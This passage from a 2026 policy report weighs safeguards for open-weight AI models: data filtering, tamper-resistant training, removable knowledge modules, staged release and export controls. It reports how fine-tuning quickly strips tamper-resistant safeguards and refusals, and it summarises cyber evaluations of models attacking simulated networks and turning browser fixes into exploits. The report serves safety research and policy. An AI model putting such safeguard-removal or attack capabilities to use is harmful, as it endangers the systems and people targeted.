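Their experience shows that filtering depends heavily on the classifier. The most accurate of the six types they tried needed too much compute to run on all the data. When they used it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged, the model's score on the weapons test rose slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents they used to compare the classifiers differed too much from real web pages. Casper and colleagues add that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to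 explain why results differ.

Filtering out individual tokens may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. If a travel article contains one paragraph on treating malaria, their method removes the medical words and keeps the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

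Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest one predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. It scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which addresses the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

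This trend may not continue. Larger models also learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses may teach them more. In an early case that Rathi and Radford mention, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English web pages. The models in *Deep Ignorance* each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion), too little to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. Llama 3.1 405B took about 1,700 times as much.

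### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, so tamper-resistant training, which a developer could apply to a finished model, would be more convenient. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, simulate an attacker who trains it further, and measure how much of the dangerous ability returns. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. They repeat this with many simulated attacks, while also training the model on harmless text so that it keeps its other abilities.

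Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 kinds of attack and claimed that it withstood hundreds of steps of further training. They called these safeguards the first for language models to strongly resist many kinds of tampering.

Later evaluations were much less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, 2025) cautioned against relying on such methods in their current state and found that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but even the best methods fail after several hundred steps when other teams test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. UK AISI concluded that people can undo current methods in minutes with a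 few dozen examples.

The developer has to guess before release which attacks to train against and cannot patch downloaded copies. Attackers can study the published weights and try as many approaches as they like.

The same caution should apply to *Deep Ignorance*, because the researchers tested their own models. They published the models, so other teams can try to run better tests.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

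Filtering also takes dangerous knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that wants to serve them has to train a second model on the full data, which is very expensive at the largest scale. Modular training is meant to avoid the second training run by keeping selected knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of a public release.

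Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed such a method at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The main part of the model learns from general text as usual. The virology module, for example, learns from all the training text about virology, while the main part learns from only some of it. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

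In their most realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens from four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each subject has its own module that can be turned on or off independently, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary model. Training five separate filtered models would have required five times as much training.

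The method also coped better with incomplete labels. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%, because unlabelled virology papers went into the general data. Even 60% is a lot of remaining ability, which Roland and colleagues explain by noting that much of what a small model learns from any text is how language works in general, and no filter removes that.

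They repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect of removing a module grew with size. However, they ran the two largest sizes only once. They measured how well the models predict text but not whether the models can carry out tasks. Their test of tamper resistance used only about half a million tokens of further training, a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

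A developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories through a hosted service. That would partly answer the objection that withholding a model harms vaccine research. The developer would have to protect the module as carefully as the weights of a closed model, because a single leak would let anyone restore the virology knowledge.

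A developer that needs only these two versions may be able to use a simpler method, training the public model on filtered data and then fine-tuning a small private add-on with data on the sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well when all the data had labels, though several add-ons interfered with one another when used together.

Anthropic cited this research in its July statement on open-weight models, but modular training is far from ready for use. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that none of its production models use the method and that it is unsure whether any ever will.

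### Which dangers these methods could cover

Filtering and removable modules both withhold knowledge, so they help most when a harmful task requires specific knowledge that ordinary users don't need.

| Danger | What the model needs | Could withholding knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specific facts and laboratory methods | Yes, according to the tests on small models |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | Specific facts, some of them close to ordinary science | Probably, but the published evidence is thinner |
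| Hacking | Programming skill and the ability to reason about code | Only a little |
| Fraud | Fluent writing and knowledge of how banks and customers communicate | No |
| Abusive text and compliance with harmful requests | A tendency to behave in a certain way, with little special knowledge | No; filtering has sometimes made models easier to misuse |

Biology is the best candidate for filtering training data because its most dangerous information comes from a small number of specialised documents, and few customers would miss it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering therefore works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusiveness. A model can learn such tendencies from almost any text, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

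Hacking is different because the same skills let a model write a program, repair a flaw and exploit one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for data filtering. Roland and colleagues built a cybersecurity module, but they trained it on research papers and tested how well the model predicted such papers. Without the module, a good programming model could still read a company's code and notice that it fails to check passwords. A developer could prevent that only by removing most of the model's programming ability, which would take away a main reason people use these models and a tool that defenders use.

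With fraud, there is even less for developers to remove from a model. A gang that writes false letters to pensioners needs a model that can imitate a polite bank clerk, and any model that drafts business letters can do that. Protection against such crimes has to come from hosts, banks and the police.

### Whether a model could work out what was withheld

A capable reasoning model might use the remaining training data to reconstruct knowledge that was filtered out. Biology textbooks explain the principles behind many dangerous techniques, and no filter could remove those principles without ruining the model for students and doctors. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined hints scattered across their training data into general knowledge that no single document contained. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from filtered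 data.

The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A hacker's model can find a flaw by reading the code in front of it, because the code contains all the necessary information. Many facts in biology, however, come from experiments. A model that has never read the results can suggest plausible answers, but someone has to test them in a laboratory, which takes time, equipment and skill. Filtering could still slow down an attacker whose model reasons very well, though by less as models made better guesses.

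The published tests don't show whether a strong reasoning model could reconstruct knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions and had no training in working through long problems, so they had little chance to do this. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong reasoning model the same search tools and several days to plan a harmless laboratory project as difficult as a dangerous one. If the two plans were equally good, filtering would offer little protection against users of such models.

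### What a regulator could require

Regulators could start by requiring developers to disclose what safeguards they use. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, mostly in a paragraph or less, and some of those passages concerned later training stages. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberate tampering. Developers may have done work they did not report, but regulators cannot check it. Reporting can still be vague in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of "individual harms" to future work.

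A useful disclosure would cover which subjects the developer filtered out, how much data it removed, how often the filter made mistakes and how the finished model performed on the filtered subjects. It should leave out the keyword list and the removed documents, which could guide an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed documents for a similar reason.

Regulators could also require outside testers to try to restore the missing knowledge before release, just as they test a model without its safeguards. UK AISI rates data selection and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important measures for open weights. The audits should come first, because they can show whether a filter worked. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting developers release models more openly as they demonstrate greater safety. Under such a system, a developer's claim of tamper resistance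 should count for very little until another team confirms it.

There is a reasonable case for going further on biology by requiring developers of the largest open-weight models to filter a narrow list of subjects out of their training data or explain why they did not. Filtering costs little compared with training, and the tests showed no loss of general ability. The rule would have to be in place well before training starts, since filtering a finished model's data would mean training it again. Notifying the European Commission a few weeks before a training run would leave too little time to design and test a good filter. Developers that train on another model's outputs would have to filter those as well.

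Regulators should not treat filtering as proof that a model is safe to publish until several things have been shown at full scale.

| Question | Best published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard work in very large models? | Filtering up to 6.9 billion parameters, modules up to 5 billion | Tests on models with hundreds of billions of parameters |
| Does it survive normal post-training? | O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction training; Roland and colleagues do not know the effect | Tests after instruction training and reinforcement learning |
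| How much tampering does it withstand? | 305 million tokens for filtering and about 0.5 million for modules | Tests by other teams with larger budgets |
| Does it help if the model can search? | Filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract | Long tasks with search tools |
| Does it reduce what people can do? | Multiple-choice questions and text prediction | Trials with people, like those that measure uplift |

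Developers have little commercial reason to run these experiments, so governments may have to pay for them. A first step could be to train two models with 70 billion parameters, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using 1.4 trillion tokens for each. Each would take about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17 days on 1,000 H100 chips at the speed Meta achieved. That is less than a sixtieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but about 26 times what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models.

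## The delay before open models match closed ones, and staged release

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for the leading open-weight models of 2026 range from about three to seven months, depending on the test. During that time, defenders who can use the closed model can repair their systems before anyone can download a similar one. Developers can extend this time through staged release, widening access in steps that may end with publishing the weights. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, but only for two weeks.

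### How to measure the lag

The usual method compares dates. For an open-weight model that came out on date D with a score of S on some test, T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S:

lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The formula does not account for the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

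When closed models improve suddenly, the time an open model takes to match an earlier closed model's score can understate how far behind open models are. Suppose closed models score 50 in January, 60 in March and 90 in April. An open model that scores 60 in July has a lag of four months, although open models may take another year to reach 90.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on what the test covers. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have and which they lack. An open model can match the best closed ones at writing programs but be far behind them at attacking programs.

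### The British cyber study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking ability by comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from previous months.

The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak code. Eighteen suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years of it, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and 8 suited people with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

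The second part was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

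AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

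AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It considers the network simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The study also covers only hacking, so it does not measure the lag in biology.

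### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Six days after that study, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a stronger open model. Moonshot had launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the institutes were able to test it before anyone could download it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on the same network attack and on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier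 US models by a wide margin* adds the average score of American models on ExploitBench.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder set.

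The institutes switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, so the table overstates how much a criminal would gain from using the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Why the estimates differ

The British study and the joint evaluation can both be right, because the first measures the delay in months and the second compares scores at one moment. In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. An open model could therefore match the closed models of February and still be far behind those of July. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make a similar jump.

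The lag varies with the test, even for a single open model. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 separately and found it further behind closed models in overall ability than in hacking.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
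| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

Epoch AI found the opposite order, though for different models. In May 2026 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. That equals 8 points on its own index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was about three months. For hacking, *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

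The October figure puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of January or February, before the April jump. If open models also took 6 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview, one would have done so in October or November 2026. The jump may take longer to copy, especially if export controls on chips and limits on what developers can learn by distilling closed models contribute to the lag. Regulators should therefore plan with a range of several months and measure the particular ability that concerns them.

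### The lag as preparation time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. A software company with early access to the best closed model can search its own code for flaws and correct them before criminals can download a model that finds the same flaws. How much time it has left depends on more than the lag:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to repair

Suppose a company that makes hospital software gets access to a closed model one month after launch. It needs three months to find and fix the flaws, and the hospitals need another month to install the new version, so the work is finished five months after launch. That is a month before a comparable open model appears if the lag is six months, but a month after if the lag is four.

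The last step, installing the fix, may be the most dangerous. Fixes to open-source software often appear in the public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Early access to a closed model helps a company find flaws in its software, but it does not protect users who install the update late.

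In biology, a lag of a few months helps much less. If a vaccine takes three years to develop and distribute and the lag is six months, the vaccine arrives two and a half years after the open model. Some other defences are quicker. Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could refuse to supply dangerous sequences. A government could introduce such checks faster than a vaccine, though probably not within six months if they required a new law. The lag therefore cannot justify publishing a model that is dangerous in biology.

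Defenders have no time to prepare if an open model is the first to reach a level of ability. GLM-5.3 came close to this on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code. Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, the lag is zero, because no closed model in the comparison had scored as high. However, the lead is about 11 of 1,507 tasks. With a dozen fewer successes, the lag would have been about two months, since Fable 5 was already available in June. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far behind Fable 5 at 78.0%. Defenders therefore had some warning of GLM-5.3's abilities. If a future open model led by a wide margin, they would have only as much warning as its developer chose to give.

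### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes several forms of limited access that can come before public weights. They can come in different orders, and some can overlap.

| Stage | What it is for | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | They find and repair flaws before the public has access | Monitor, restrict or end access |
| The public uses a monitored service | The developer sees what kinds of misuse people attempt | Improve filters and ban users |
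| Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | Defenders build specialised tools | Monitor use, keep safeguards in place and end access |
| Anyone can download the weights | Private use, free modification and independent research | Nothing about copies that people already have |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of the first stage. It gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this to security researchers' custom of privately telling a software company about a flaw before publishing it. As an example of fine-tuning, Thinking Machines cites the team that won a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, with a model it had fine-tuned to find and repair flaws.

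Thinking Machines also wants vetted safety researchers to be able to examine a model's internal workings before the weights are public. Most of what researchers know about how easily people can remove a model's refusals comes from studying open weights. Giving the vetted researchers copies of the weights could be riskier than giving them hosted access, because a single leak would amount to a public release.

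Every new group of users includes people who may misuse the model, but a slower release is not always safer, because defenders gain little from studying a model that others have already overtaken. Thinking Machines wants to widen access only when the evidence supports it, and accepts that a model may never reach the last stage. It has promised a more detailed framework, but has yet to decide what evidence would justify the next stage, what would halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. The plan is mainly for its future models, because it judged that Inkling added no material risk to what was already available.

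### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It published them two weeks later, on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

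Z.AI released the model in three stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled environments, then Z.AI opened its hosted service to others and finally published the weights. The exact length of the first stage is unclear, but DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month while the weights were still private, so the partners had exclusive access for less than two weeks. In the same period, Z.AI published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence.

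*不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.AI and more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University and Tencent, found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. They rated 1,097 of these as medium or high severity, and some could have caused widespread crashes on Android, Windows and macOS. The teams had begun reporting the flaws to China's national databases so that the software's makers could fix them. Z.AI also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

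Most of this happened before the two-week delay. The teams had started after the release of GLM-5.2 in June, and Z.AI announced the total on the day it launched GLM-5.3. It is harder to establish what the company learned during the two weeks, because its model card gives scores on public tests but no findings from the additional safety evaluation, and does not mention any changes made as a result.

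Two weeks is also a short time to fix any problems. Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Z.AI had announced the length of the delay in advance, without saying what results would extend it. A company that wants to learn from a staged release should be prepared for a bad result, so it should publish the conditions for going ahead and let the date depend on them.

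Z.AI's licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. These organisations are the hosts most likely to monitor their customers already.

Whether the release was dangerous is disputed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI replied that the tests of Kimi K3 suggested less cause for alarm. But GLM-5.3 did far better than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so the Kimi K3 results offer little reassurance. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks two months later support Brockman's concern, although they were tests and not criminal attacks.

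Even so, Z.AI deserves some credit for warning the public about its own model, giving defenders a head start and delaying the release when no law required it to.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for releases of this kind. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

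- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with as much money and skill as a developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, including after a skilled team has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

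A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified for misuse | Publish the weights with proper documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer a hosted service while evaluating whether to publish |
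| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a fixed limit in a field such as hacking or biology | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The framework sets lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Once the weights are released, people can run the model without the controls that reduce some of the risk in a hosted service, and one skilled team can remove the model's safeguards and share that version with everyone else. A level of hacking ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too high for a downloadable one.

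Z.AI's own models are a good argument for such a margin. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved only through further training. Within two months of GLM-5.2's release, that training had more than doubled the ExploitBench score, and Z.AI writes that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could have attempted the same. A safety assessment of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed much of the ability that further training could add.

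The framework does not state how much lower the limits should be, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different zones. Resilience is an even harder problem because, as Tse and colleagues say, the same model may be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, but public weights reach every society at once. A developer in Beijing that judged the risk by the defences of Chinese banks would also be making the decision for hospitals in Malawi. Judging by the least prepared countries would be cautious, but it could rule out many useful models.

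It is also unclear how a model moves from yellow to green. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which belongs in the yellow zone. But once the weights are public, most of the precautions that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. Publishing the weights makes sense only if tests have shown that the risk was lower than feared or defences have since improved. Z.AI has not published evidence of either for GLM-5.3.

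### Other developers' rules and proposals

Meta has its own policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* counts Meta among the companies that set capability thresholds in advance. Tse and colleagues write that nobody had yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They cite Meta's framework as a developer's admission that methods for monitoring such models after release are still immature.

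The value of such a policy depends on whether outsiders can see the company apply it. When Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, it released no assessment of the models under the safety framework it had at the time. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the framework did not commit Meta to releasing one.

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers of access that can be permanent. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as with some medical databases. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The think tank also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

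These tiers differ from Thinking Machines' stages mainly in who sets the standard. The think tank wants government safety institutes and outside specialists to develop common thresholds and tests, because companies now reach different conclusions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those scores do not prove that R1 was as dangerous as Claude Opus 4, but this was hard to check without a shared test.

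### Competition between developers

All these stages and tiers are voluntary, and a company under pressure can skip them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any single developer from holding back, and that it is unclear whether voluntary commitments would survive that pressure.

The pace of releases in 2026 supports this concern. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in June, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 drew level with Kimi K3 in August. A developer that spent six months on a staged release would probably publish a model that several rivals had already surpassed. The delay might also give defenders little extra time. If two companies have equally capable models and one waits six months while the other publishes after one, defenders gain only one month.

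Short delays are easier to sustain because the developer can make money as the only seller of the model while the weights are private. Z.AI could charge for GLM-5.3 for two weeks without competition from other hosts, and Moonshot AI planned up to 11 days of hosted access before it published Kimi K3. Slow repairs would need a delay of many months, which would bring more pressure to publish than a delay of a few weeks.

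A regulator could set a minimum delay for every model above a given level of hacking ability. Developers would have to offer the model only to vetted defenders and through a monitored service for, say, 90 days, and could publish its weights only after an outside body had reviewed the results. Developers willing to wait would then lose nothing to competitors under the same regulator. Developers in other countries could still publish sooner, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

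## Export controls, bans and agreements aimed at foreign open models

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American export law does not cover published weights. The United States can restrict Chinese developers' access to training chips and closed American models, and it can restrict American companies' use of Chinese models. These measures can slow future models or influence law-abiding users, but they cannot remove a model that people have already downloaded. China could do more, because it can stop its own developers before they publish. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that might prevent them from publishing the largest models.

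### Where a national rule stops

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026.

If Congress required any developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, Moonshot AI, in Beijing, could ignore the law and upload its next model to Hugging Face. An American court could order Hugging Face to take down the page and forbid Amazon to host the model, but it could not make Moonshot withdraw the file from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, where people in the United States could still download it. The EU has the same difficulty with foreign providers, although its AI Act applies to them once they place a model on the EU market.

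*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. For a foreign model, the possible chokepoints are the chips it needs, the closed models it may learn from, and the companies that host or buy it.

### American export law and published weights

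Section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations excludes published technology and software from their scope. Something counts as published if it is available to the public, for example on an open website, with no restrictions on sharing it further.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to a customer in India, but not to post them publicly. The rule did not cover Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public and whose training compute was also below the threshold.

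The department judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds a practical reason, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That is a good reason not to control copies, but the government could still tell an American developer to delay the first upload.

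The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nothing has replaced it and that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Tech Policy Press and a guest on the podcast ChinaTalk instead describe the controls as unenforced. The result is the same for open models, but the government could revive an unenforced control on closed weights faster than it could write a new one.

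Congress or the department could also narrow the exemption for published material. The regulations already do this for ready-to-print firearm files, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would face two objections. It is unclear whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are. According to an article in Just Security, export controls would also force developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access. Both objections are weaker for a rule covering only the few models that fail a test for serious danger, but such a rule would bind American developers and leave Moonshot free to publish.

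### The June 2026 directive on two closed models

The government has acted much more forcefully on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

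Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the directive four days later. Fable 5 was available to the public again on 1 July. The EU had been offered access to Mythos in early June but lost it within days.

The legal basis was doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. An essay from the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, since the weights never leave the country. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export, although some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology.

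Whether or not it was legal, the directive worked within a day because Anthropic could switch the models off, which no developer can do once the weights are public. American policy has therefore restricted individual answers from a hosted model but not the export of a complete published model.

### Six measures against Chinese models

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted American officials to look for ways to restrict Chinese models.

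| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports | In force, with some sales open to case-by-case review | Training of future models in China | Published weights and training on Chinese chips |
| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | Chinese companies' use of rented American chips | Published weights and computing inside China |
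| Action against distillation | Mainly company terms and account bans; a July bill would let companies share more information | Accounts that collect a closed model's answers | Models already trained on those answers |
| Entity List | Z.AI listed since January 2025; officials have threatened further listings | American supplies to a listed company | Downloads of that company's models |
| Government procurement ban | Under discussion since July | Public agencies and possibly their contractors | Other users |
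| Ban on use by US companies | Under discussion since July | Businesses and hosts in the United States | Private copies and users abroad |

American policy on chip exports has changed several times. According to AI Central, a commentator's blog, the administration partly relaxed its restrictions in December 2025 and began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case in January 2026. In March, members of Congress responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill to build tracking technology into exported chips. Prosecutors brought three smuggling cases that month.

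China is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American computing power and was two years behind. Tests of published models suggest a gap of months, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of the shortage with better methods, distillation or chips abroad.

The best objection to chip controls in this field is that they give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open release lets developers around the world improve a model when its maker lacks the hardware to do so alone. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the model, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software. Chip controls may therefore both delay Chinese models and make them more open.

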